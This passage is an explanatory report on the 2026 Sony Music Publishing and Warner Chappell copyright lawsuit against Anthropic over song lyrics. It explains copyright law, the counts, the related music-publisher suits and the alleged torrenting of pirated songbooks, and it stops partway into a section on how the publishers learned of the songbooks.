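# The Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics

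## The lawsuit and the copyright law it rests on

On 28 August 2026 two groups of music publishers, led by Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, sued the artificial intelligence company Anthropic and two of its founders, Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, for copyright infringement. They filed the suit in the United States District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic makes Claude, a series of language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and write new text in reply to a user's request, or prompt. The publishers allege that the defendants copied the lyrics and sheet music of their songs without permission, partly from pirated books, and that Anthropic trained Claude on such copies. They also allege that Claude reproduces the lyrics for users and that Anthropic removed copyright notices and songwriters' names. *Sony and Warner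 Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic rejected the allegations and promised to fight them in court.

### The parties and the court

A civil case begins with a complaint, which states the facts the plaintiffs allege and the laws they believe the defendants broke. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is 48 pages long and lists 35 plaintiff companies ("the publishers"). Twenty-four are in the Sony group, with main offices in New York, and the other eleven are in the Warner group, based in Los Angeles. Several trade under the names of particular catalogues, such as Jobete Music and Famous Music on the Sony side and Cotillion Music and Gene Autry's Western Music Publishing on the Warner side.

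Anthropic is a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco. Amodei is its chief executive and Mann is a member of its technical staff. Both worked at OpenAI, a rival developer, before founding Anthropic with other former colleagues in 2021. The publishers seek to hold the two men personally liable, but only for downloading pirated books. They bring their claims about training, Claude's answers and the missing copyright notices against the company alone.

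Copyright is federal law in the United States, so the case belongs in federal court, and the publishers chose this district because all three defendants live or do business there. The case, number 5:26-cv-09217, is in the district's San Jose division, and the publishers have demanded a jury. Oppenheim + Zebrak and Pryor Cashman represent them. Oppenheim + Zebrak is also lead counsel for Universal, Concord and ABKCO, the music publishers who began suing Anthropic over lyrics in 2023 (Music Business Worldwide, *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic*, 2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a website that follows AI copyright litigation, counted this as the thirteenth copyright suit against Anthropic and expected it to go to Judge Lee, who already had three of the earlier music cases.

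### Compositions, recordings and music publishers

American law treats a song and a recording of that song as two works with separate copyrights. According to the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, a musical composition is the music together with any accompanying words, and its authors are normally the composer and the lyricist. A sound recording is a fixed series of sounds, and its author is the performer, the producer or both. Owning one copyright does not give a person the other. For example, each singer who records Leonard Cohen's "Hallelujah", which is on the publishers' list, makes a new sound recording of the same composition. The office's *Circular 50* explains that after the first recording of a song is released, other performers may make their own if they pay the owner of the composition.

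Music publishers acquire the rights in compositions from songwriters or earlier publishers, then promote the songs, license them and share the income with the writers. Record labels typically hold the rights in recordings. Sony and Warner own businesses of both kinds, so the two are easy to confuse. No label is a plaintiff in this suit, although *Sony, Warner Music Sue Anthropic Over Songs Used in AI Training* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, ends by calling the plaintiffs "labels". The suit is about words and written music, and the publishers do not claim that Anthropic infringed rights in any recording.

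Ownership can be divided further, because several publishers may each hold a share of one composition. The publishers describe "Uptown Funk," for example, as a work they own in part. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* notes that divided ownership can expose an AI company to more than one lawsuit over the same song. Axios lists lyrics and composition as separate components, but under copyright law the lyrics are normally part of the composition.

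Lyrics earn money even when nobody plays the song. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say that lyric websites pay for the right to display the words, sell advertising beside them and typically return part of that revenue to the publisher. Lyric aggregators and social media platforms also take licences. Licensed companies produce printed and digital songbooks of sheet music, which usually include the lyrics. The publishers also say that they have licensed compositions to AI companies that compete with Anthropic. A licence to display lyrics normally requires the website to show the song's title and its writers' names. These details are copyright management information (CMI), which is information attached to a work that identifies it, such as its title, writer, owner and copyright notice.

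These licences matter to the dispute because, according to the publishers, Anthropic has described lyrics as "freely" available online. The publishers reply that readers can look up lyrics for free only because websites have paid to display them, and that permission to display lyrics to readers does not allow an AI company to copy them in bulk.

### Exclusive rights, infringement and fair use

Copyright is a bundle of separate rights. Section 106 of the Copyright Act, which can be read in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works* and, for its closing clauses, in FindLaw's *17 U.S.C. § 106*, reserves certain acts to the owner and to people whom the owner authorises. The publishers rely on four of them:

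- reproducing the work, that is, making copies of it;
- preparing derivative works, meaning new works based on the original, such as a lyric rewritten in another singer's style;
- distributing copies to the public;
- displaying the work publicly.

The publishers do not invoke the right of public performance. The separate right over digital audio transmission covers only sound recordings, so it does not apply to this case.

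Anyone who violates one of these rights is an infringer, under section 501 in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Law of the United States*. To prove direct infringement, in which the defendant itself does the unlawful copying, distributing or displaying, a plaintiff therefore has to show that it owns the right and that the defendant did something the right covers. The rights are separate, so a person who downloads a file and passes it on can violate two of them. Contributory infringement is liability for intentionally bringing about someone else's infringement, so the plaintiff has to prove both the other person's infringement and the defendant's intent.

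The publishers assert that they owned or controlled every composition on their two lists at the relevant times and that each is registered with the Copyright Office. Copyright does not depend on registration, because it begins when the author fixes the work in some lasting form.

Copying without permission is still lawful if it is fair use. Section 107, as the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §107. Limitations on exclusive rights* sets it out, provides that fair use "is not an infringement of copyright", and it gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research among its examples. Those examples do not decide a case. A court weighs four factors, which the University of Rochester lists in short form:

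1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work, such as whether it is creative or factual;
3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part is;
4. what the use does to the work's value or to its actual and possible sales.

A judge could accept the defence for one of an AI company's acts and reject it for another, because downloading a songbook, training a model on it and showing a user the lyrics of a song are separate acts with different purposes. The publishers drafted their claims with this in mind, and call the torrenting of each work "a separate and standalone act of infringement", whatever Anthropic did with the file afterwards.

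### How a language model learns from text

Engineers first collect and clean a very large body of text, the training corpus. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and the software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and styles of writing through this process. It may also retain some passages closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. In a second stage, called finetuning, people and other AI models judge the model's answers, and the engineers adjust the model towards the answers they want. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music give a broadly similar account and emphasise the copying. They argue that Anthropic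 makes one copy of a lyric when it gathers it and another when it converts it into tokens, and that it infringes again with each new version of Claude because it assembles a new corpus every time.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action that book authors brought in the same district, that using copyrighted works to train language models was "quintessentially transformative" (quoted in Hong). A transformative use serves a new purpose, which favours fair use under the first factor. But the court also described Anthropic's conduct with pirated books as "straightforward piracy but at massive scale". Anthropic settled the case in September 2025 for $1.5 billion, and the publishers now take much of their evidence from the case's rulings and unsealed documents.

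### The four counts

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music bring four counts, or legal claims, against Anthropic. Each count is based on one of two song lists, Exhibit A or Exhibit B. Counts I and II concern torrenting, which means downloading files through BitTorrent, a system in which each downloader normally also uploads pieces to others. Anthropic allegedly torrented from Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi), two online collections of pirated books.

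| Count | Alleged conduct | Defendants | Statute (17 U.S.C.) | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement by torrenting | Copying and distributing songs by torrenting books and sheet music that contain them | Anthropic, Amodei and Mann | §§ 106(1), 106(3) and 501 | Exhibit A |
| II. Contributory infringement by torrenting | Directing and inducing other people at Anthropic to torrent | Amodei and Mann | §§ 106(1), 106(3) and 501 | Exhibit A |
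| III. Direct infringement | Scraping websites, downloading datasets, scanning books, training models and generating lyrics in Claude's answers | Anthropic | §§ 106(1)–(3), 106(5) and 501 | Exhibit B |
| IV. Removal or alteration of CMI | Removing or altering identifying information, or distributing works knowing that it is missing or altered | Anthropic | § 1202(b)(1) and (b)(3) | Exhibit B |

Count III is the broadest, and the publishers list seven acts under it. The first three are ways of acquiring lyrics: scraping them from websites, downloading collections that other people had compiled, and cutting up and scanning printed books. The fourth is using lyrics to train both public and unreleased models. The last three concern what Claude writes: exact or nearly exact lyrics, adaptations "in the style of" the publishers' songwriters, and new lyrics that compete with the publishers' own.

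The claim about competing lyrics fits the statute least well. Section 106 does not give songwriters a right to be free of competition, and a new lyric that takes no protected words from an old one is hard to describe as a copy or a derivative work. Such competition is more relevant to fair use, whose fourth factor is the effect on the market. The publishers also argue that Claude's lyrics harm this market as a result of Anthropic copying their lyrics to train it.

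Count IV rests on section 1202, which concerns the information attached to a work rather than the exclusive rights in section 106. The publishers must prove that Anthropic intentionally removed or altered that information, or distributed copies knowing that it had been removed. They must also show that Anthropic knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that this would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement. It would therefore not be enough to show that a lyric reached Claude without its writer's name.

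### Why reports disagree about the number of songs

Exhibit A lists the songs that the defendants allegedly torrented. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music say there are "hundreds or more", including "Livin' On a Prayer", "September" and "Great Balls of Fire". Exhibit B lists tens of thousands of songs that Anthropic allegedly copied in all other ways. Exhibit A is shorter because it could include a song only if the song appeared in a book or a piece of sheet music in the pirate libraries, whereas websites and web-derived datasets contain millions of lyrics.

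News reports give different figures for the number of works involved. The Reuters report in Claims Journal says Anthropic pirated "hundreds" of lyrics and pieces of sheet music, which matches Exhibit A. Axios reports "tens of thousands" of compositions, which matches Exhibit B. Both figures are sound, but neither covers the whole suit. Hong wrote that the complaint covers at least "thousands if not tens of thousands" of works, but the complaint uses those words for the publishers' estimate of how many times BitTorrent users probably shared each pirated work.

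The publishers call both lists "illustrative and non-exhaustive" and intend to ask the court for permission to add songs as they learn more from Anthropic's records.

### What the publishers want besides money

The publishers seek up to $150,000 for each infringed song and up to $25,000 for each violation involving copyright management information (CMI). Three of their other requests could affect how Anthropic builds its models.

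The publishers ask for a permanent injunction that would forbid Anthropic, the two founders and anyone acting with them from infringing the publishers' rights. It would cover the songs in both exhibits "without limitation", so it could extend to the rest of the publishers' catalogues, which hold millions of compositions.

The publishers also want the court to order Anthropic to account for its training data. Anthropic would have to identify the publishers' lyrics "and other copyrighted works" on which it trained its models, so the order would reach well beyond music. Anthropic would also have to explain how it collected and processed these works and name any third parties that helped. So far it has published only general descriptions of its training data, such as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

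Finally, the publishers ask the court to have all infringing copies of their works destroyed under its supervision, with a sworn report from the defendants afterwards. Under section 503(b), in the US Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, a court "may" order this as part of a final judgment, so the judge would decide. The publishers do not expressly ask for the destruction of any Claude model, but they allege that Anthropic encodes their lyrics into Claude's memory, and section 503(b) also covers articles "by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced". If the publishers win, the two sides could well argue over whether a model that can recite a lyric is such an article.

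### How a judge can decide claims before trial

A defendant's first chance to end a case is usually a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. The judge does not weigh evidence, so a plaintiff who defeats the motion has not yet proved anything. If the motion succeeds, judges often let the plaintiff rewrite the claim and try again.

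Universal, Concord and ABKCO brought the first lyrics suit against Anthropic in October 2023. The court dismissed their CMI claim and their claims of secondary infringement (liability for infringement by others, which includes contributory infringement) but let them amend, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025). Anthropic then moved to dismiss the amended claims, and the judge denied the motion in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). The publishers' allegations about Anthropic's guardrails, the measures meant to stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted text, persuaded her to let the contributory infringement claim proceed. In another ruling, a California federal judge dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and Amodei over more than 20,000 songs, again with permission to amend,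 according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

Summary judgment comes after discovery, the stage in which the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses. The judge then looks at the evidence and, if the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter, applies the law and decides all or part of the claim without a trial. The publishers in the 2023 case asked for such a ruling on 23 March 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they want the judge to hold that Anthropic infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's answers, and that neither was fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* describes a hearing in music publishers' dispute with Anthropic over lyrics at which the judge complained that she could not get clear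 answers about the categories of AI output at issue. In the Sony and Warner suit, any factual dispute that survives both kinds of motion would go to the jury, unless the parties settle first.

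## The other music publishers' lawsuits against Anthropic

By Hong's count, music companies had already brought four suits against Anthropic when Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music filed theirs in August. Another followed in October 2026. The August suit put the publishing arms of all three major music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, in litigation with Anthropic, as Music Business Worldwide noted. An Anthropic spokesperson called the August suit "the third lawsuit from the same lawyers" and accused them of "recycling allegations". It was the third suit from those lawyers, and the earlier cases show why the accusation of recycling is partly correct.

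### Concord I and the refused torrenting claims

Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed the first case, which lawyers call Concord I, on 18 October 2023 in the federal court in Nashville. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) named Anthropic alone, and the case covers 499 songs. They justified suing in Tennessee on the grounds that Concord has its headquarters in Nashville and that Anthropic supplied Claude to people in the state. The docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2024) records an opinion by Judge Waverly Crenshaw on 24 June 2024 and the case's transfer to Northern California two days later. Judge Eumi Lee now has the case.

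The three companies claimed that Anthropic infringed directly by training Claude on their lyrics and through Claude's answers, and that it removed CMI. They also claimed contributory and vicarious infringement over what Claude's users did. A defendant is vicariously liable for others' infringement that it profited from and could have controlled.

Early in 2025, Judge Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the lyrics while the case continued. According to Loeb & Loeb, she found the request too broad and saw no proof of irreparable harm. She dismissed the secondary and CMI claims on 26 March, and the publishers filed an amended complaint on 25 April (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She let the amended claims proceed on 6 October, according to Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025).

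Universal, Concord and ABKCO learned from Judge Alsup's July 2025 rulings in Bartz that Anthropic had used BitTorrent to download books from LibGen. In August they asked Judge Lee for permission to amend their complaint again to add a claim over the downloads, arguing that LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025). Anthropic objected. The companies replied that a refusal would force them to file a separate case, splitting closely related claims, as Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025) reported.

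On 8 October 2025, after a hearing, Judge Lee refused the publishers' request to add the torrenting claims. She gave her reasons orally and her written order does not set them out, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). The best available guide to her reasons is Anthropic's argument, as Universal, Concord and ABKCO later described it, that the torrenting had nothing to do with the existing claims and that adding it would "fundamentally transform" the case. She may have ruled for Anthropic without fully adopting that argument.

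### Concord II

On 28 January 2026, the three companies filed the second lawsuit they had threatened, which lawyers call Concord II. Unlike the first, it includes a piracy claim (Bloomberg Law, *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim*, 2026). The complaint (2026) names Amodei and Mann as defendants alongside Anthropic. It lists 714 songs that the defendants allegedly torrented and 20,517 that Anthropic allegedly used in training Claude and in its answers. News reports put the amount sought at more than $3 billion, roughly the statutory maximum of $150,000 for each of the 20,517 songs.

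Universal, Concord and ABKCO divided the training claims between their two cases by date. Concord I covers the earlier Claude models, and Concord II covers those Anthropic released after the April 2025 amendment, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and any still in training.

Both cases shrank in April 2026, just after the Supreme Court narrowed contributory infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case that Sony's record company lost to an internet provider. On 20 April the three companies dropped their contributory and vicarious claims in Concord I "with prejudice", so they cannot bring them again (Concord Music Group, *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice*, 2026). They then filed a complaint without those claims, and the case was paused for 90 days, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second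 Amended Complaint* (2026). Both sides have asked for summary judgment. Konnath's *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to rule that its training is fair use.

In Concord II the companies moved their contributory claim from Anthropic to Amodei and Mann. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) attributes the change to the Supreme Court's ruling and to new evidence about the two men's intentions. The companies also dropped the vicarious claim, this time without prejudice, according to AI Musicpreneur. In November 2026 the court dismissed claims in Concord II but allowed the companies to amend them.

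### BMG, Round Hill and the October 2026 suit

BMG, another large music publisher, sued on 17 March 2026. BMG Rights Management's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses Anthropic of torrenting and scraping. Axios reports that the suit involves 493 compositions.

Round Hill Music, an independent publisher, sued Anthropic on 17 August 2026, eleven days before Sony and Warner did, and sued the AI music generator Suno the same day. iMusician counts six plaintiffs, who own or control all or part of 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings. *Round Hill Sues Anthropic, Suno Over AI Copyright Claims* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that Round Hill alleges Anthropic trained Claude on the lyrics of at least 500 songs, including music by James Brown and the Kinks. Round Hill seeks up to $1 billion from each company, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic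 for up to $1bn apiece*. Five hundred songs at $150,000 each would total $75 million, so the larger figure must depend on many more songs, other kinds of damages, or both.

The sixth suit became public on 22 October 2026. Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog* identifies the plaintiff in its public summary only as "a music holdings company". The company alleges that Anthropic pirated songs from the internet, removed their CMI and trained Claude on them.

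The table gives the position in early December 2026. A dash marks a detail that the reports discussed above do not give.

| Plaintiffs | Filed | Works | Claims | Individual defendants | Judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, Concord, ABKCO (Concord I) | 18 October 2023 | 499 | Direct infringement; CMI (contributory and vicarious claims dropped) | None | Lee | Both sides have asked for summary judgment |
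| Universal, Concord, ABKCO (Concord II) | 28 January 2026 | 714 torrented; 20,517 other | Direct infringement; contributory infringement by torrenting; CMI (vicarious claim dropped) | Amodei, Mann | Lee | Claims dismissed in November 2026 with permission to amend |
| BMG | 17 March 2026 | 493 | Direct infringement; CMI | None | Lee | Hearing on partial dismissal due 24 February 2027 |
| Round Hill and affiliates | 17 August 2026 | At least 500 | Direct infringement; circumvention of access controls; CMI | – | – | Pending when last reported |
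| Sony Music Publishing, Warner Chappell Music | 28 August 2026 | Hundreds torrented; tens of thousands other | Direct infringement; contributory infringement by torrenting; CMI | Amodei, Mann | Lee expected | Pending |
| A music holdings company | Reported 22 October 2026 | – | Piracy and training; CMI | – | – | Pending when last reported |

### How much of the Concord II complaint reappears

The Sony and Warner complaint closely follows the Concord II complaint. Both are 48 pages long and present their allegations in nearly the same order. Many sentences match almost word for word, including the estimate of how often BitTorrent users shared each pirated work. The requests for an injunction, an account of the training data and the destruction of infringing copies are also nearly identical.

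The counts match less exactly, mainly because Concord II has changed since January.

| Sony and Warner, August 2026 | Concord II as filed, January 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| I. Direct infringement by torrenting | I. Direct infringement by torrenting | None apart from the songs |
| II. Contributory infringement by torrenting, against Amodei and Mann | III. Contributory infringement, against Anthropic | The January claim concerned infringement by Claude's users |
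| III. Direct infringement by other means | II. Direct infringement in training and output | Sony and Warner also list scraping, downloading datasets and scanning as infringing acts |
| No equivalent | IV. Vicarious infringement | Sony and Warner never brought this claim |
| IV. Removal or alteration of CMI | V. Removal or alteration of CMI | None apart from the songs |

The April changes brought Concord II's claims into line with those that Sony and Warner filed four months later. The changes added the claim that appears as Count II of the new suit, so Sony and Warner were not the first to make it.

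Much of the factual account is also the same. Both complaints allege that Mann torrented about five million books from LibGen in June 2021, and that Anthropic took two million more from PiLiMi a year later, after its engineers checked which books it already had. Both quote an employee who greeted the second library with "zlibrary my beloved". Both describe a dataset of captions from 173,651 YouTube videos, a book-scanning programme modelled on Google Books, and a discussion among Anthropic's founders about which software best stripped footers from web pages. Some songs, including "Eye of the Tiger" and "California Gurls", appear in both complaints, perhaps because different publishers own shares of them.

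This repetition is a weak reason to object to the new case. Anthropic allegedly downloaded each library once, and the libraries held works belonging to thousands of copyright owners. Each owner has to prove the same downloads to recover damages for its own songs, and all of them would naturally draw on the rulings and unsealed documents in Bartz.

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music also add a good deal, most importantly a wider range of models. They accuse Anthropic of infringing through every public version of Claude they list, from Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, whereas Concord II leaves the earlier models to Concord I. The early models matter for the claims about Claude's answers because Universal, Concord and ABKCO allege that Anthropic had only very limited guardrails before they first sued.

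The publishers could also draw on evidence that the earlier cases had produced since January:

- In his formal answer to the Concord II complaint, Mann admitted discussing LibGen with Amodei and stated that Amodei approved the download. The publishers quote this against both men.
- Court filings in Concord I contain answers in which Claude allegedly gave users the words of six songs that the publishers partly own, including "Uptown Funk" and "We Belong Together". In January Universal, Concord and ABKCO had mostly promised that discovery would reveal such answers from the newer models.
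- The publishers allege that Anthropic trained at least one commercial Claude model on text written by another model, which had itself learned from pirated books. The January complaint noted only that Anthropic denied using those books to train commercial models.

The publishers also expand the argument about market harm with a new passage on how songs with AI-written lyrics could reduce their share of streaming royalties. They leave out the long account of what Anthropic knew about its users' requests, which had supported the secondary claims. The January complaint has Amodei calling LibGen "sketchy", while the August complaint quotes "sketchy AF" from Mann. Both men may have used the word, but a jury deciding what each knew would need to know which of them wrote each statement.

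### Who represents whom

Five lawyers from Oppenheim + Zebrak, including Matthew Oppenheim, appear on both the Concord II complaint and the Sony and Warner complaint. The firm also acts in Concord I. It works with Coblentz Patch Duffy & Bass and Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman in Concord II, and with Pryor Cashman in the Sony and Warner case. According to Hong, BMG and Round Hill have other lawyers, so the charge of recycling by "the same lawyers" does not apply to them.

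### Why the publishers sue separately

The book authors in Bartz sued as a class, with a few named plaintiffs representing everyone in the same position. Neither Concord II nor the Sony and Warner complaint explains why music publishers have not done the same, but class action rules and the nature of music publishing suggest several reasons.

Class actions mainly help people whose claims are too small or too numerous to bring one by one. Sony and Warner control millions of compositions and can pay for their own case. To certify a class, a court must also find that the questions its members share outweigh their individual ones, and ownership of songs is a serious difficulty. The pirate libraries' catalogues list books by title, author and ISBN, which helps to identify who owns a novel, but a songbook with one ISBN may contain a hundred songs, each with several part-owners.

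Control over settlement is probably just as important. A class settlement sets terms for every member who does not opt out, while a publisher with its own case can hold out for more money or combine a settlement with a licence. On 12 August 2026, for example, BMG licensed its songs to Suno and settled its complaints about past use, while its suit against Anthropic continued. According to Music Business Worldwide, BMG also expected to complete a merger with Concord in the last quarter of 2026, which could bring two of the separate cases under common ownership.

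Separate cases can still go to one judge. Under the Northern District's Civil Local Rule 3-12, cases are related if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and giving them to different judges would probably duplicate work or produce conflicting results. The judge with the earliest case decides whether a later one qualifies. If it does, the court normally reassigns it to that judge. Concord II began with a San Francisco case number and now has a San Jose number and Judge Lee's initials.

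Related cases remain separate, but Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge to hold joint hearings or trials, or to consolidate the cases, if they share a question of law or fact. Even consolidated cases each keep their own judgment and right of appeal, as the Supreme Court held in *Hall v. Hall* (2018). Judge Lee could hear the music cases together and still reach different results, for instance because one publisher had better evidence of Claude reproducing its lyrics.

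The arrangement carries more risk for Anthropic than for the publishers. Sony and Warner were not parties to the case brought by Universal, Concord and ABKCO, so they may still argue fair use if those publishers lose on it. If Anthropic loses, a judge has discretion under *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979) to stop it from contesting the issue again. In practice, a loss for either side would influence the other cases, particularly those before the same judge, and a ruling from the Ninth Circuit appeals court would be binding in all of them.

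### Anthropic's motion against BMG

In its October 2026 motion in the BMG case, Anthropic made arguments that it could also use against Sony and Warner. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) describes the motion as a 16-page request to dismiss part of BMG's amended complaint. Anthropic did not ask Judge Lee to dismiss the claims about copying songs for training.

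Anthropic first asks the court to dismiss with prejudice the claim that Claude's answers infringe, but only for models released after Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued in October 2023. BMG gave six examples of such answers. Anthropic argues that all six come from an investigator's 2023 statement for Concord I, so they cannot show what later models do. It also argues that BMG itself describes the later guardrails as stronger.

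Sony and Warner also rely on six songs and take their examples from the Concord I file. But their examples are answers to requests from outside users, which are harder to dismiss as an investigator's tests. The argument would still have some force if those answers turned out to come only from early models.

Anthropic also asks the judge to dismiss BMG's whole CMI claim. It relies on *Doe v. GitHub*, a September 2026 decision in which the Ninth Circuit treated a language model's answers as new works, from which nobody had removed any CMI. On training, Anthropic argues that BMG has not plausibly alleged that the company stripped CMI from BMG's songs or had the intent and knowledge the statute requires. Sony and Warner bring their CMI claim under the same section but describe the choice of software in detail, so their claim may be stronger on training than on Claude's answers. Judge Lee is due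 to hear the motion on 24 February 2027.

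## Torrenting songbooks from pirate libraries

Count I of the Sony and Warner suit concerns how Anthropic obtained books, regardless of how it used them later. The publishers allege that Anthropic, Amodei and Mann copied hundreds of songs by torrenting pirated songbooks, and that the torrenting also sent copies to other users. Judge Alsup had already ruled in Bartz that fair use did not excuse Anthropic's pirated library, so the publishers start from a strong position. They still have to show that their songs were in the files, that Anthropic uploaded as well as downloaded, and that they sued in time.

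### How BitTorrent works

In an ordinary download, one server sends the whole file. BitTorrent shares the work among everybody who wants it:

1. The user opens a small torrent file or link, which identifies the content and the pieces that make it up.
2. The user's program finds other computers, known as peers, that hold some or all of the pieces. The peers together form a swarm.
3. The program requests different pieces from different peers and checks each one when it arrives.
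4. As soon as the program has a piece, it offers that piece to peers who lack it, while it goes on downloading the rest.
5. When the download is complete, the program can keep supplying the file to others, which users call seeding.

In *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a ruling in a case against Meta, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described BitTorrent as a tit-for-tat system because users who upload get faster downloads. BitTorrent programs therefore normally upload unless the user tells them not to.

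Downloading a songbook copies it, and uploading it to other people distributes it. The Copyright Act reserves these rights separately to the copyright owner, in sections 106(1) and 106(3). The Ninth Circuit held in *Columbia Pictures v. Fung* (2013) that uploading and downloading copyrighted material both infringe. Pleading both will not double the publishers' statutory damages, because a court awards those once for each work. But the distribution claim gives the publishers a second argument. An AI company can argue that it downloaded a book to train a model, but that purpose hardly explains why it also uploaded the book to other people.

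### Proving that Anthropic uploaded

The publishers infer the uploading from how BitTorrent works and cite no record of it. The inference is probably enough for a complaint, but they would need more evidence at trial. Many BitTorrent programs let users cap their uploads, and a program sends nothing if no peer asks for the pieces it holds. The Ninth Circuit said in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon.com* (2007) that distribution requires actual dissemination of a copy.

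The best proof of uploading would be Anthropic's own records, such as the settings and upload logs of Mann's BitTorrent program and network records for the computers involved. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege that Mann posted a screenshot of his torrenting on Anthropic's internal Slack channels. BitTorrent programs usually display how much a user has uploaded, so the screenshot could be important evidence for either side. The publishers would then have to connect the uploads to their songs. This could be difficult because each LibGen torrent contains about a thousand books, and the pieces Anthropic uploaded may have come from other books.

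The plaintiffs in Judge Lee's Meta case, who own adult films, had the kind of evidence Sony and Warner lack. They used detection software to record torrenting of their films and traced 157 downloads to 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta. Counting other addresses they linked to the company, they alleged 6,008 downloads of at least 2,396 films between 2018 and 2025. They also alleged that those addresses kept distributing 1,335 of the films for at least three days after the downloads finished.

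They had difficulty showing who had downloaded the films. Meta suggested that employees, contractors or visitors had done so for personal use. Judge Lee found it plausible that Meta was responsible, partly because several addresses had downloaded files with the same word in their names on the same day, as an automated program might. Sony and Warner, by contrast, have strong evidence of who ran the LibGen download, but so far they can only infer that he uploaded anything.

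There may also be a legal obstacle. *Kadrey v. Meta* is a proposed class action by book authors over Meta's use of pirate libraries. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that Meta might have a defence to the authors' distribution claim "based on the mechanics of torrenting", but he did not explain it. The defence may be that each peer receives only fragments from any one uploader, so no uploader gives anyone a whole book.

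Judge Chhabria added that this defence might not work against a claim of contributory infringement, and he reluctantly let the authors add one, based on Meta helping other BitTorrent users to infringe. Sony and Warner's contributory claim accuses Amodei and Mann of inducing infringement by people at Anthropic, and does not cover infringement by other BitTorrent users. If the distribution claim failed because of this defence, the publishers would be left with the claim over downloading unless they amended their complaint.

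### What the Bartz court found

The main facts about the downloads come from the *Order on Fair Use*, which Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in Bartz on 23 June 2025. He wrote that Mann downloaded at least five million copies of books from LibGen in June 2021, and that Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from PiLiMi in July 2022. Both knew that the books were pirated. The files contained the full text of the books, as ebooks or scans, and Anthropic also downloaded each library's catalogue.

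Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music quote further details from a second Bartz ruling, issued in July 2025. Mann used BitTorrent for the LibGen download and set up a program to pause it if his disk filled up. PiLiMi was a copy of Z-Library, another pirate site, which held many of the same books as LibGen. Anthropic's engineers therefore compared their five million LibGen copies with the seven million available from PiLiMi, and torrented only the two million they did not already have. The second download is harder to describe as careless because the engineers had examined what they were taking.

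The publishers write that the Bartz court determined "as fact" that Mann knew the LibGen books were pirated. This makes the finding sound more final than it was. Judge Alsup was deciding Anthropic's own motion for summary judgment, and he accepted the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies for that purpose. He granted the motion on training and on the scanning of print books that Anthropic had bought, but denied it on the pirated library, which he sent to trial. The parties settled before trial, so no jury decided what Anthropic did. Alsup's June order contains no finding that Anthropic uploaded books.

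Mann's admissions about LibGen in his answer to the Concord II complaint may therefore be more useful to the publishers. Anthropic contests the torrenting claims in that case, but it did not include them when it asked Judge Lee to dismiss other parts of the complaint in August 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

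### How the publishers know about the songbooks

Bartz concerned novels and non-fiction. Sony and Warner now allege that the same downloads contained their songs. Universal, Concord and ABKCO had already made the same claim about their own songs in Concord II.

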